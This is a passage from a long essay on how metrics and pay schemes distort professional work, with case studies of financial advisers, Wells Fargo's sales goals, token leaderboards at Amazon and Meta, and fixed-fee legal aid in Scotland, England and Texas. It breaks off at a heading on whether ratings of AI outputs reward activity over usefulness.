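Linnainmaa and colleagues found that advisers went on holding bad funds after they left the industry, when they had no clients left to persuade. This suggests that they hadn't knowingly held bad funds just to tell clients they owned them too, which would cost an adviser with $200,000 in savings about $6,000 a year. Inertia may partly explain why they kept the funds, since a retired adviser might never get round to selling.

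*Costly Financial Advice* (2015), an earlier draft, reports that advisers did sometimes make trades that served only themselves, but that differences in belief explained most of the differences in what advisers earned.

If the adviser is sincere, some obvious ways of catching him will fail. A client who suspects steering might ask what he owns himself, and his truthful answer would reassure her without making her better off. A regulator looking for intent to defraud will not find it. If his firm stopped paying commissions, he would probably still recommend the same funds the following week.

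Commissions may still be to blame even if the adviser is sincere. Years of selling active funds may have persuaded him that they are good. Or advisers who preferred cheap index funds may have earned too little and left, so that mostly believers remained. To choose between these explanations, we would need to know what advisers believed before they entered the industry.

### Who leaves and who stays

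Scoring can change a profession by changing who stays in it, even if every member could truthfully say that she has always worked the same way. Suppose a firm has 50 lawyers who like to settle early and 50 who like to fight, and it scores them all on hours. Each year 20% of the settlers leave because they keep missing the target, while only 5% of the fighters leave. The firm replaces them with equal numbers of each kind. It will have about 28 settlers after ten years and 20 in the long run.

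Something similar happens when advisory firms merge, but the change is for the better. *Employee Misconduct Declines Post-Merger*, a trade-press article, describes research by the economists Heather Tookes and Emmanuel Yimfor on 510 deals between 2011 and 2020. Misconduct disclosures at the acquired firms fell by 17% to 22% in the three years after a deal, mainly because problem advisers tended to leave rather than because those who stayed reformed.

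*The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) found that 7% of American advisers had a misconduct record, and more than 15% did at some of the largest firms. About half of advisers lose their jobs after misconduct. According to the trade publication International Adviser, 44% of those find another job in the industry within a year.

The NBER paper *The Labor Market for Financial Misconduct* estimates that past offenders are five times as likely to commit misconduct as comparable advisers in the same firm and place. The allegations commonly include misrepresentation, unauthorised trading and fraud, and the median settlement is $40,000.

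The firms that hire these advisers tend to pay less and have worse records themselves, which Egan and colleagues call "matching on misconduct". They also found more misconduct at firms with retail customers, and in counties with older, less educated and higher-income residents. They suggest that some firms specialise in clients who cannot judge an adviser, while others use a clean reputation to attract clients who can.

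This is good evidence that offenders can find work again, but weaker evidence that firms keep people because they score well, since the records cover complaints and settlements, not sales. A firm might hire an offender because he brings in commissions or because he costs less, and the lower pay fits the second reason at least as well. It is therefore plausible that firms select advisers by score, but these studies do not establish it.

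### Copying colleagues

Stratton Oakmont was an investment firm with a reputation for fraud. After it was expelled from the industry, many of its advisers moved to other firms. *Is Fraud Contagious?* (Dimmock, Gerken and Graham, 2015 draft) reports that these advisers' new co-workers soon began to commit similar frauds.

The story suggests that misconduct spreads, but a firm willing to hire from Stratton Oakmont may already have employed people who admired Stratton's methods. Gerken calls this the "birds of a feather" explanation in the University of Kentucky's *Gatton Prof Finds Financial Fraud Can Be Contagious*.

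The published version of *Is Fraud Contagious?* (2018) uses mergers to test whether misconduct spreads between co-workers. When two firms merge, advisers in one branch may start working beside people with misconduct records, while those in another branch of the same firm do not. Neither group chose its new colleagues, and comparing branches within the same merger controls for anything the merger did to the firm as a whole. Advisers whose new co-workers had a history of misconduct became more likely to commit it themselves.

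According to a trade-press summary of *Is Fraud Contagious?*, the effect was larger among demographically similar employees. This supports the explanation that employees copy each other's misconduct, because people probably talk more to colleagues who resemble them, whereas a careless new branch manager would affect everyone alike. The researchers also write, in an article for the American Association for Physician Leadership, that honest employees rarely make dishonest ones more honest. Tookes and Yimfor found that misconduct can still fall after a merger if enough offenders leave.

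There is therefore good evidence that professionals copy misconduct from their colleagues. A lawyer who learns from a colleague to write needless memos breaks no rule, so she would not appear in records like these. Lawful habits like this might spread even more easily, since nobody gets dismissed for them, but the merger study did not test this.

### When the score becomes the goal

Campbell thought that American officers in Vietnam had come to treat the body count as an aim of the war. Accounting researchers call this surrogation, which happens when managers lose sight of the goal a measure represents and act as though the measure were the goal. A partner who says the firm served its clients better this year because it billed more hours is surrogating. A lawyer who games the timesheet is not, because they still know the difference between hours and good service and exploit it.

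In *Lost in translation*, the accounting researchers Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012) ran two experiments on how pay affects surrogation. Managers surrogated less when their pay depended on several measures of the same goal, perhaps because people with several imperfect measures are more likely to remember that none of them is the goal itself. In a follow-up, *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems*, people who had helped to select the strategy also surrogated less.

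Pay makes surrogation worse but isn't necessary for it. The seminar abstract *Surrogation* describes a later experiment in which the presence of a measure was enough to cause surrogation, even when no money depended on it. The results also fit the theory that thinking about the measure takes less mental effort than keeping the real goal in mind. If measures have the same effect in law firms, a firm's lawyers may still judge themselves by hours after it abolishes its bonus for hours but keeps circulating the ranking.

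These experiments show that surrogation can happen, but not how much of it happens over a career, where professional training might protect people or years of scorecards might make it worse. Surrogation is also hard to recognise in practice, because a manager who has forgotten the goal acts much like one who ignores it for convenience.

### Wells Fargo, 2002 to 2016

The American bank Wells Fargo shows how learning, selection and copying can work together for years. The independent directors' *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017) presents the findings of the law firm Shearman & Sterling, which interviewed 100 people and searched more than 35 million documents.

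The branches had to sell more accounts, cards and other products every year. Managers called the targets "50/50 plans" because they expected only half of the regions to meet them. Daily reports ranked districts by sales. In early 2012 a branch banker who averaged about nine qualifying sales a day could earn a $250 bonus for the quarter, and one who averaged 13 could earn $800.

Each new target also built on the previous year's sales, including accounts that customers had never wanted. Suppose a branch opened 1,000 accounts, customers wanted only 900 of them, and its target then rose by 10% a year. If demand stayed the same, the branch would have to open 200 unwanted accounts the next year and 310 the year after.

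Warnings reached the bank's managers long before the public heard of the problem.

| Year | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Investigators find that almost a whole Colorado branch gamed a sales campaign | Some dismissals, a task force and ethics training |
| 2004 | An internal memo projects 680 gaming cases for the year, up from 63 in 2000 | More training and detection, but no change to the sales model |
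| 2011 | Dismissed staff in California write to the chief executive that managers condoned their conduct | Another task force |
| 2012 | Regional managers complain that the goals produce unwanted accounts | Slightly lower goals for 2013 |
| 2013 | The Los Angeles Times reports on the sales pressure | Lower goals for 2014, still out of reach |
| 2015 | The Los Angeles City Attorney sues | Outside consultants look for suspect accounts |
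| 2016 | The bank settles with regulators and the city | An end to product sales goals |

Wells Fargo judged the quality of its sales by the share of new accounts that received more than a trivial deposit. That share fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012, then rose above 95% by 2016 as the bank eased its sales goals and watched sales more closely. Reports of sales misconduct rose from 288 in the second quarter of 2007 to 1,469 in the last quarter of 2013, then fell to 958 in early 2016. The number of reports depends partly on how hard a bank looks for misconduct, but reports fell after 2013 even though Wells Fargo was looking harder, which makes it more likely that conduct improved.

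Staff found ways to raise the quality figures as well. When a new account had to hold $100 to count as a sale, some moved a customer's money into it from another account to make it look used. One branch manager falsified customers' phone numbers, and told her staff to do the same, so that the bank could not survey those customers. The head of the Arizona region told a manager to stay above the 87.5% minimum for funded accounts, but not to aim for 100%, because that would mean missing sales.

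Employees had clearly learned which activity was scored. Some held back accounts in December so they could open them in January, when a sales campaign raised their daily targets. One branch manager's teenage daughter had 24 accounts.

Hiring and promotion probably reinforced this. Between 30% and 41% of the division's staff left each year, and witnesses said the bank regularly promoted people for their sales, which put inexperienced sellers into management. This is more direct evidence of selection by score than advisers' misconduct records, but it still rests mainly on what witnesses remembered.

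The methods also spread between branches. One East Coast manager had learned on the West Coast to tell customers that debit cards came with their accounts. The head of the Arizona region took it from last to first in the sales rankings within two years, and the bank sent other regional leaders to study her techniques.

### Who knew at Wells Fargo?

In the 1,341 case files the lawyers read, most of the dismissed employees admitted what they had done. They usually blamed sales pressure and seldom mentioned bonuses. They had an obvious reason to blame pressure, as Wells Fargo's directors concede, and the files were not a random sample. Still, the admissions make it hard to argue that these employees had confused the score with the customer's interest.

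It is harder to tell what the executives understood. In 2013 the chief executive, John Stumpf, learned that the bank was dismissing about 1% of its branch division's staff each year for sales misconduct. He concluded that the other 99% were behaving properly. But the 1% included only people the bank had caught, and it caught a new group each year. Between January 2011 and March 2016 the bank dismissed about 5,300 people.

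Other executives called unwanted accounts "slippage" and considered them a normal part of selling. They might have been surrogating, since they treated the number of products sold as proof that the bank was meeting customers' needs. Yet in 2004 Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the branches, had written to Stumpf that paying bankers for sales per day alone was "asking for trouble". She clearly understood the difference between the score and the goal then, but she may later have lost sight of it or decided that changing the model would cost too much.

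The suspect accounts barely raised the bank's favourite measure, the number of products each customer held. That figure was 6.16 in late 2013, and removing every unfunded or potentially unauthorised account would have lowered it by at most 0.04 in any quarter. But for a banker with a daily quota, one more account could determine whether the manager called again that afternoon.

Wells Fargo agreed to pay $185 million in the 2016 settlements. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Wells Fargo sales practices report*, staff had opened as many as 2.1 million accounts without customers' permission. This figure is an upper limit because the bank's consultants could identify only accounts that looked suspicious. By April 2017 the board had fired five senior executives for cause and taken back or withheld more than $180 million in pay, including about $69 million from Stumpf and $66 million from Tolstedt.

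The directors were investigating a bank they were supposed to oversee, so they had reason to blame the executives. Bloxham (2017), in *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers*, accused them of passing over the board's own role. Tolstedt had declined an interview on her lawyers' advice, and the lawyers rejected the findings, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Report blames retail executive for Wells Fargo sales scandal* (2017). These objections mostly concern who was responsible, which does not affect the figures for funded accounts and dismissals.

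### Token rankings at Meta and Amazon

Something similar happened much faster at some technology companies in 2026. AI models process text in small pieces called tokens, and companies often pay for AI by the token. A token count therefore measures how much AI an employee uses, but not whether she uses it for anything worthwhile.

At Meta, an employee built a leaderboard that ranked colleagues by the tokens they used and gave them titles such as "Cache Wizard". The Week's *Tokenmaxxing* takes this account from a report by The Information and adds that the leaderboard has since been taken down. The top user reportedly averaged 281 billion tokens, over an unstated period, at a cost of "hundreds or thousands of dollars". These figures seem inconsistent, because even at a dollar per million tokens the bill would have been $281,000.

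Amazon wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week, and in early 2026 it began tracking token use on internal leaderboards. The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards* cites a Financial Times report that staff were automating unnecessary tasks with MeshClaw, an internal tool for building AI agents, to climb the rankings. The figures officially played no part in performance reviews, but one employee told the newspaper, "Managers are looking at it."

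That employee described the pressure at work first-hand, though anonymously. Another told the newspaper that "some people" used MeshClaw only to raise their token count. This is a statement about colleagues, so it has the same weakness as the lawyers' reports of padding. The press reports make it likely that some Amazon staff ran needless tasks, but they do not show how many did or what share of the tokens was wasted.

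Amazon's later decisions lend the story some support. Constantin's *Tokenminimizing* (2026) reports that by June the company had scrapped its leaderboard, and that Meta, Uber and AT&T were capping employees' AI use. In October Amazon issued new guidelines telling engineers that usage is not the goal, according to the summary in Tom's Hardware's *Amazon tells engineers to stop 'tokenmaxxing' to look productive*. Tech Times UK's *Amazon Warns Engineers Against 'Tokenmaxxing' as AI Usage Targets Risk Backfiring* (2026) reports that the company warned that usage targets can drive up costs. Amazon may have acted because it saw staff wasting tokens, or because of the bill and the bad press.

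Some investors defend the rankings. Sonya Huang, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, told The Wall Street Journal that "we all should be tokenmaxxing", because it gets employees used to a new technology. Her argument is reasonable for employees who have never tried the tools, but less so for those already near the top of the rankings. *Kako praćenje učinkovitosti korištenja AI-ja učiniti besmislenim?*, an article in the Croatian magazine Bug, cites a study by Jellyfish, a company that sells engineering analytics, which found that the heaviest users consumed about ten times as many tokens as the average but saw only twice the productivity gain.

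Wells Fargo kept its sales goals for 14 years after the Colorado case, whereas Amazon scrapped its leaderboard within about six months of introducing it. Tokens are easier to inflate than accounts, since an employee can leave an agent running overnight without a customer's name. Wasted tokens are also easier for the company to notice, because it pays for them. Wells Fargo's unwanted accounts cost the bank money too, but they appeared in its reports as sales.

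Amazon could hardly have replaced its staff so quickly with people who liked spending tokens. If the reports are right, employees' behaviour changed mostly through learning, perhaps with some copying. Employees who run a pointless task to climb a ranking also know that the task has no other use.

### More code, fewer careful readers

A coding target can raise output without such obvious waste. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues normally review before the company merges it.

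*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Little changed when the officer announced the target, which the company reached in the tenth month. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept growing as they gained experience.

The pull requests became larger, whereas splitting one change into several, the easiest way to game this target, would have made them smaller. A greater share were new features and bug fixes. Extra working days accounted for at most a fifth of the increase. He and colleagues therefore found little sign of the simplest kinds of gaming.

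Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests as before, and automated review soon covered more of them than human review did. The remaining human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The two-task model predicts this kind of neglect, because the company's target counted merged changes but not careful reading. Reviewers may also have had too much to read, whatever their incentives.

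The company later reversed the same share of changes as before, which suggests that quality held up. But with twice as many changes, that meant about twice as many reversals. Review also helps colleagues learn the code, and the reversal rate would not show whether they were learning less.

Developers chose when to start using AI and how heavily to use it, so the exact size of its effect is uncertain. The study also doesn't separate the effect of the target from other changes at the company around that time, so it can't show that the target changed what the engineers valued.

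A count of coding activity can make AI's effect look better than it is, even when nobody has set a target. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and counted their commits, the changes they save. Tools that complete a line of code raised commits by 40%. The cumulative increase was 140% with interactive coding agents and 180% with autonomous ones.

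The number of projects rose by only 50%, and the number of releases (versions made available to users) by 30%. A developer who used to make 100 commits and 10 releases would now make 280 commits and 13 releases, or about 22 commits per release instead of 10. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to human bottlenecks in production. They estimate that AI is a poor substitute for the remaining human effort, so producing code faster does little to speed up the other steps.

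They also looked at four large app marketplaces and found moderately more new apps but no increase in total usage. According to MIT Sloan's summary, downloads and user reviews did not rise correspondingly. Such a gap can appear even if every developer is trying to write useful software, so it isn't evidence of metric gaming. But a manager who ranked developers by commits would see output nearly triple while app usage stayed about the same.

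## Does scoring something else solve the problem?

When paying for hours, pages or trades distorts professional work, the simplest remedy is to stop. A government or a law firm can instead pay a flat fee, the same sum for every case of a given type. Holmstrom and Milgrom's builder does good work on such a fee because he doesn't mind how he divides his day. But the Spectator's writer predicted in 1864 that solicitors paid an agreed sum would do as little as they could. Governments have since tested his prediction by changing how they pay lawyers for defendants who cannot afford one.

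### Standard fees in English magistrates' courts

In 1993 the government introduced standard fees for legal aid in the magistrates' courts of England and Wales, which deal with less serious crimes. The fees reflected average costs rather than the work in each case. The Law Society, which represents solicitors, challenged them and lost. According to The Independent's *Standard fee for legal aid work lawful* (1993), the judges accepted fees that were reasonable over a succession of cases.

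The standard fee covered preparation, routine letters and phone calls, and advocacy, but solicitors still claimed separately for some other work. Within the limits of the fee, a solicitor earned nothing for another hour of preparation but was still paid for another hour of the separately claimed work. *Standard fees for legal aid* (Fenn, Gray and Rickman, 2007) compared cases from before and after the change and found that lawyers substituted one kind of work for the other, as the two-task model would predict.

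An earlier study by the same economists also found more work outside the standard fee, and found that lawyers split one case into several claims. Tata and Stephen (2007), in *When paying the piper gets the 'wrong' tune*, note that other researchers strongly criticised the study's assumptions, and that one wrote a rebuttal of the claim about splitting. Even so, like the fixed sum per document in the Act of 1881, a fixed sum per case creates a temptation to split work, because it pays a lawyer more for two small cases than for one large one.

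The fees also rose in steps. Legal Action Group, which publishes guides for lawyers, describes a lower and a higher limit, with solicitors able to claim their full costs above the higher one. In an invented example where the lower limit is £300, a solicitor gets £230 if her costs stay below it and £420 if they go over. If her costs stand at £290, one more £15 phone call earns her an extra £190. Such a fee discourages work over most of its range but strongly encourages it just below each limit.

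The government did get cheaper defence. Hansard (1999) records that average payments to defence lawyers in these courts rose by 11% between 1991–92 and 1997–98, while prices rose by 18%, so payments fell by about 6% after inflation. Neither that figure nor the lawyers' claims can show whether defendants got worse advice.

### Scotland pays £500 a case

In April 1999, Scotland replaced itemised bills with fixed payments for solicitors defending people in its summary courts, where there is no jury. Solicitors received £500 for a case in a sheriff court, or £300 in a district court, which handled less serious cases. The payment covered everything from a plea of not guilty to the first half-hour of a trial. The government chose amounts that it expected to cut spending on these cases by about 21%. A minister accepted that there would be "some element of swings and roundabouts", meaning that solicitors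 would lose on hard cases and gain on easy ones.

Tata and Stephen studied the results for the Scottish Executive, using court and payment records, a survey and interviews. The change was sharpest in precognitions, the interviews through which the defence finds out what prosecution witnesses will say. Under the old system, a solicitor could claim £21 an hour for this work and hire an agent to do it for about £8, making a profit of about £13. Some solicitors had abused this by taking statements nobody needed. After 1999, they could claim nothing for the hour but still had to pay the agent. One solicitor told the researchers that he kept hiring agents for his first four fixed-fee cases, then stopped because of the bills.

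Officials at the Scottish Legal Aid Board thought that most cases needed no precognitions, because the strength of the evidence was obvious. A solicitor replied that you cannot know how complicated a case is until you have looked into it. Instead of taking precognitions, many solicitors relied on informal summaries from the prosecution, which came largely from the police.

Lawyers also saw less of their clients. Almost a third of the 62 solicitors interviewed by telephone said they had less contact with clients because of the new fee, and half thought the same was true of other solicitors. One said a client whose life might be ruined deserved half an hour of his time but would get three minutes.

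The effect on pleas surprised ministers, who wanted guilty defendants to admit guilt sooner. Full-rate legal aid was available only after a not guilty plea, and the £500 covered everything up to the trial. A solicitor therefore earned most for his time by entering a not guilty plea, collecting the fee and changing the plea at the next hearing, called the intermediate diet. In the 49 sheriff courts, the share of cases that ended at this hearing rose by 3.5 percentage points after the fee changed, and the share that reached a trial with evidence fell by nearly two points. But 78% of the net increase at the intermediate diet came from cases that would otherwise have ended at the first hearing, so overall the flat fee made cases end later.

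Stephen, Fazio and Tata (2008), in *Incentives, criminal defence lawyers and plea bargaining*, concluded more cautiously that money may influence how defence lawyers behave. That caution is right, because the whole country switched on one day, leaving no Scottish courts on the old fees for comparison. The researchers could compare each court only with its own past, though they allowed for an earlier reform that had made intermediate diets compulsory. The new fee was also low as well as flat, and a flat fee of £700 might have had much milder effects.

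Two-thirds of the solicitors said defence work had become less effective. They had an obvious reason to tell researchers that a pay cut had harmed their clients, but most of the prosecutors interviewed, whose income did not depend on legal aid, also thought defence work had declined. Some people on both sides believed that more innocent people were being convicted. The study could not confirm this or rule it out.

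The cost of each case fell, but total spending apparently did not. *Fixed payments* (Tata and Stephen, 2006) reports that by 2001–02 the average firm was handling 38% more of these cases than before the change and earning 37% more from them. For every 100 prosecutions, legal aid paid for 53 defences, up from 44, possibly because solicitors had begun to apply separately for side matters that they used to include in the main bill. Specialist firms also claimed more from a separate budget for advice.

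In the Scottish Government's *Evaluation of the Reforms to Summary Criminal Legal Assistance and Disclosure*, solicitors also said that the fixed fee restricted what they could do on a case. English and Welsh defence lawyers interviewed for an article in The Justice Gap, a magazine about law, thought that falling fixed fees might affect their advice on pleas, the cases they took and how thoroughly they worked. These opinions are consistent with the Scottish court records, though they are weaker evidence.

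### The same lawyer with two kinds of client

Unlike the Scottish studies, which compare different years, a study from Texas compares the same lawyer's work in the same year. The Texas Tribune's *How judicial conflicts of interest are denying poor Texans their right* (2019) reports that most of the state's counties hire private lawyers to defend poor people and generally pay them a modest flat fee. These lawyers also have clients who choose and pay them.

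In *Is Your Lawyer a Lemon?*, Agan, Freedman and Owens (2018) used court records from Bexar County, which includes San Antonio. Defendants with court-assigned lawyers were 50% more likely to be convicted than those who hired their own. Differences between the cases explained between a third and a half of such gaps, and the tendency of weaker lawyers to take assigned work explained at most a third. Giving defendants lawyers more like those people choose for themselves made little difference.

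The researchers suspect that effort largely explains the rest. The same lawyers finished assigned cases about 13% sooner than comparable private cases. Assigned cases ended sooner even for clients on bail, who don't have a jailed client's reason to want a quick result. In a 2010 survey, lawyers also reported filing fewer motions and spending fewer hours on assigned cases.

The flat fee gave lawyers a reason to do little work on assigned cases. A lawyer could take $500 for a case that ended in a guilty plea, which paid for two and a half hours at the local private rate of about $200 an hour. But private defence lawyers often charge flat fees too. One San Antonio firm quoted $1,000 to $4,000 for a minor drug case, enough for five to 20 hours at the same rate. So a flat fee doesn't lead to thin work by itself. The amount matters, and perhaps so does the client's power to choose a lawyer, since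 the county gave a lawyer his next assigned case regardless of what he had done in the last one.

Until July 2009, a lawyer who got an assigned case dismissed had to submit his hours, which a judge could cut, while a lawyer whose client pleaded guilty got a flat fee without review. The county then offered a flat fee for dismissals too, and defendants' results improved slightly. Agan and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive. The improvement makes sense, however, because the old rules had made a guilty plea the easiest result to get paid for.

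### A share of what the client wins

A contingent fee ties the lawyer's pay to the client's result, giving him a share of whatever she recovers and nothing if she loses. In *Lawyers' Choice*, Johnson (1980) worked out what lawyers would do if they cared only about profit. An ideal lawyer would keep working until one more hour cost the client as much as it was likely to bring her. A profit-seeking lawyer paid by the hour would work past that point, while one on a contingent fee would generally stop short of it.

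Suppose a lawyer can earn £200 an hour on other cases. A client paying that rate would want any hour of work that added more than £200 to her recovery. If he instead takes a third of the recovery, an hour that adds £300 earns him only £100, so he would earn more on another case. He stops when another hour would add less than £600, and leaves undone any work that would add between £200 and £600 an hour.

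Paying the lawyer a share of the money changes the client's own interest too, as in the baker's case. On a one-third share, her lawyer would get £10,000 for the six hours it takes to settle. Going to court would earn him another £3,333 for 144 more hours, or about £23 an hour, so he would advise her to settle. That was the right advice when she paid by the hour. Now she would keep £20,000 from the settlement but almost £26,700 from a win, because the extra hours cost her nothing. She may well resent him for refusing to go to court.

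Lynn Baker explains in *Facts About Fees* that clients accept settlements that are too low because nobody can value a case precisely, and they hired the lawyer partly to do it for them. A contingent-fee lawyer has reason to be pessimistic about a trial, while an hourly lawyer has reason to be optimistic. Baker also thinks the market gives clients some protection, because a lawyer who settles one claim cheaply sets a low price for his next claim against the same company. This would help someone injured by a common product more than someone with a one-off claim over a broken oven.

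For a long time, the only systematic test of such predictions was a study of 60 cases. Kritzer and colleagues then interviewed 371 lawyers paid by the hour and 267 on contingent fees about randomly selected cases for *The Impact of Fee Arrangement on Lawyer Effort* (1985). Wider American research from that period, based on interviews with more than 1,300 lawyers, found that hourly and contingent-fee lawyers seemed to behave much alike. The money at stake affected how long they worked, but the other side's actions affected it more.

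Herbert Kritzer, who has studied lawyers' fees for decades, later reviewed the evidence. He found no evidence that any type of fee made unethical behaviour more likely overall, though he thought the type of misconduct probably varied with the fee. In her reply, Lynn Baker accepted this and used it to criticise the ethics rules. American rules require a reasonable fee, although the price is the part of legal work that clients can judge most easily. They also require a written agreement for contingent fees but not for hourly ones, though she knew of no published data showing that contingent fees were worse.

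Scholars disagree about contingent fees. Kritzer (2002) defended them against common criticisms in *Seven Dogged Myths Concerning Contingency Fees*, and the legal scholar Lester Brickman attacked his work. In *Advocacy and Rhetoric vs. Scholarship and Evidence*, Kritzer accused Brickman of relying on anecdotes and horror stories.

Kritzer's finding is weaker evidence about distortion than it seems. Few researchers had looked, so the lack of evidence gives little reason to think that all fees are equally safe. Most of the harm in question also isn't misconduct. A lawyer who stops when another hour would add £500 to the recovery has broken no rule, and neither has a Scottish solicitor who decides that a case needs no precognitions.

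### Death rates of heart surgeons

An outcome measure seems more promising in medicine, where a patient's survival matters to everyone and is easy to record. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart bypass surgery, adjusted for how ill the patients had been. Patients could use these report cards to avoid bad surgeons, and surgeons had a reason to improve.

Surgeons whose death rates were published also had a reason to avoid patients likely to die. Suppose a surgeon operates on 95 people who each have a 1% risk of death and five who each have a 20% risk. He should expect about two deaths. If he turns the five away, he should expect about one death, and his published rate should fall by about half without any change in his skill. A perfect adjustment for risk would remove this advantage, but a surgeon who examines a patient can notice frailty that isn't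 recorded in the database.

David Dranove and colleagues tested for this in *Is More Information Better?* (2003). They studied Medicare patients who might need heart surgery, because a study of only those who had surgery would miss the patients surgeons had refused. They compared New York and Pennsylvania with the rest of the country, before and after the report cards.

Dranove and colleagues found that doctors and hospitals did select patients. The report cards also improved the match between patients and hospitals. On balance, though, hospitals in the two states used more medical resources and patients did worse, especially the sickest. The researchers concluded that the report cards had harmed patients, at least in the short run. Surgeons may have responded differently once they were used to the report cards, or once the states had better ways of adjusting for risk.

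Contingent fees also lead to selection, since a lawyer paid only for winning will turn down weak cases. Lynn Baker counts this as a benefit because it keeps hopeless claims out of the courts. A claim with little chance of success is often not worth bringing, but a very sick patient may have the most to gain from an operation even though she is the most likely to die in it.

### Legal duties and bans on commission

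A regulator can impose a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to put the client's interests first, instead of changing what professionals are paid for. In 2016 the US Department of Labor issued a rule that would have imposed this duty on brokers advising people about retirement accounts.

*Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty* (2022), by Mark Egan, Shan Ge and Johnny Tang, examines how that duty affected sales of variable annuities, insurance products that many Americans buy for retirement. Insurers paid brokers from 0% to more than 10% of what the customer invested, and brokers tended to earn more for selling worse annuities. Sales were about five times as sensitive to the broker's interest as to the investor's.

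After the department proposed the rule, sales of high-expense annuities fell by about half. Brokers paid more attention to expenses, and insurers made cheaper products more widely available. The wider availability matters because even an honest broker can't recommend a good annuity if no insurer offers one. Egan and his co-authors estimate that investors were better off overall, but this depends on their model of what investors want, and the fall in sales doesn't show what people did with their money instead.

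A federal appeals court struck down the rule in 2018. The department tried again in 2024, but judges in Texas blocked the new version before it took effect. Regulation Best Interest therefore still governs most brokers' advice to ordinary investors. It lets brokers earn commissions but makes firms abolish sales contests, quotas and bonuses that reward selling particular securities within a limited period, incentives much like the branch campaigns at Wells Fargo.

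Britain went further at the end of 2012, when it banned financial advisers from taking commission from product providers on new investment recommendations to ordinary savers. Clients and advisers now agree a charge instead. The same reforms required advisers to be better qualified. A 2014 review by the consultancy Europe Economics for the Financial Conduct Authority found that sales had shifted away from products that used to pay high commissions.

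We would expect this result if commissions had been steering the advice. A market-wide ban is also harder to get around than India's disclosure rule, which covered a single product. But the British ban ended only one conflict of interest. An adviser who charges a yearly percentage of his client's investments may still be slow to tell her to pay off her mortgage, because the money would come out of the investments he charges for.

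### What worked in the laboratory

Real reforms usually change several things at once. Uwe Dulleck, Rudolf Kerschbamer and Matthias Sutter separated the effects of some of these changes in a laboratory experiment with 936 participants, reported in *The Economics of Credence Goods* (2011). Some participants played customers with either a minor or a major problem. Others played sellers, who chose the treatment and the bill. Only the seller knew which problem the customer had, and the customer learned only whether the treatment had worked.

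The researchers then changed the rules. Under liability, the seller had to provide a treatment that solved the problem. Under verifiability, he could charge only for the treatment he had provided. They also tested what happened when customers could recognise sellers from earlier rounds, and when sellers competed for customers.

Liability helped a great deal and verifiability very little, although in theory either should have been enough. Reputation also had little influence. Competition lowered prices and maximized trade, but without liability it did not make the market more efficient.

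Verifiability may have helped less than expected because it works only when prices are right. Suppose a cheap treatment costs the seller 2 and an expensive one costs 6. If he charges 5 and 9, he makes 3 on either and has no reason to choose the wrong one. If he charges 6 and 8, he makes 4 on the cheap treatment and 2 on the expensive one, so he gains by undertreating. An accurate bill won't stop him, and an exact timesheet has the same limitation.

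Liability in the experiment was also much stronger than anything a client can get from a court, because the rules made inadequate treatment impossible. A Scottish defendant who pleaded guilty because nobody had interviewed a witness would have to find out what the witness would have said before suing. Liability is therefore more promising for a garage, whose customer knows whether her car runs, than for legal advice. Liability also stops undertreatment but not overtreatment.

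### The clients nobody takes on

Most remedies leave the professional free to choose his clients, and some make certain clients less attractive. In British financial advice, for example, advising someone with £10,000 may take almost as much work as advising someone with £200,000. A £1,000 fee would take 10% of the first client's savings but only 0.5% of the second's. Under the old system, commissions from large sales could pay for advice to people who bought little or nothing.

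The number of advisers fell around the time of the ban, and many firms stopped serving small savers. Regulators came to call the result the "advice gap". The ban wasn't the only cause, since the new qualification requirements also drove some advisers out and large banks were leaving the business. Some of the lost advice wasn't worth having. A saver who would have bought a costly fund may be better off leaving her money in the bank, while one who needed help with a pension is probably worse off.

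Legal aid for immigration and asylum cases in England and Wales has a similar gap, although the price to the client isn't the cause here. In *How Immigration Legal Aid is Paid*, Summers (2026) analyses a contract that relies heavily on fixed fees. If the fee is £600, a firm earns £150 an hour on a case that takes four hours, but only £40 an hour on one that takes 15. Because far more people need help than firms can take on, a firm earns the most by choosing the quick cases. Summers compares this to a supermarket that stacks its goods high and sells them cheap.

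He warns that he is analysing what the contract rewards, not how firms behave. Many firms are charities, and others take hard cases out of conviction. But he does include the story of Samir, a computer science student who claimed asylum after political violence at home. Samir described a lawyer who dismissed his questions, made mistakes in his statement and, after the claim failed, said he no longer had the capacity to represent him. Samir didn't blame the lawyer, because so few do this work. If the lawyer had given Samir more time, he might have had to turn someone else away.

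The contract's safeguards against this show how hard it is to repair a score by adding more rules. Firms must average a minimum amount of work across their fixed-fee cases, but that average doesn't measure whether any one client got what she needed. If a case takes long enough, the firm can switch to hourly pay. The Legal Aid Agency then examines that claim individually, so a long case brings more paperwork and more risk of losing money. When the government proposed the scheme, it promised that other lawyers would review the quality of firms' work, but reviewers can read only the files of people a firm has accepted.

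Summers suggests that the government consider hourly pay with more trust in lawyers' records, or narrower fixed fees. The scheme already pays a separate fixed fee for attending an asylum interview. A fee for such a limited task can't be far too high or far too low, as a single fee for a whole case can. The scheme also pays advocates in repeated instalments, so they earn more for a longer hearing. Hourly pay would make hard cases easier to accept but would bring back the worry that led to fixed fees, that lawyers were billing more and more hours for the same work.

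The remedies that worked best changed more than the score. The American fiduciary rule affected both what brokers recommended and what insurers sold, and the British reforms combined a ban on commissions with higher standards for advisers. In the laboratory, competition helped customers most when sellers also had to solve the problem. When flat fees were low and little stopped lawyers from cutting corners, lawyers mostly went from doing too much work to doing too little. For clients like Samir, the pay also has to be high enough that someone will take the case.

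## Do ratings of AI outputs reward activity over usefulness?

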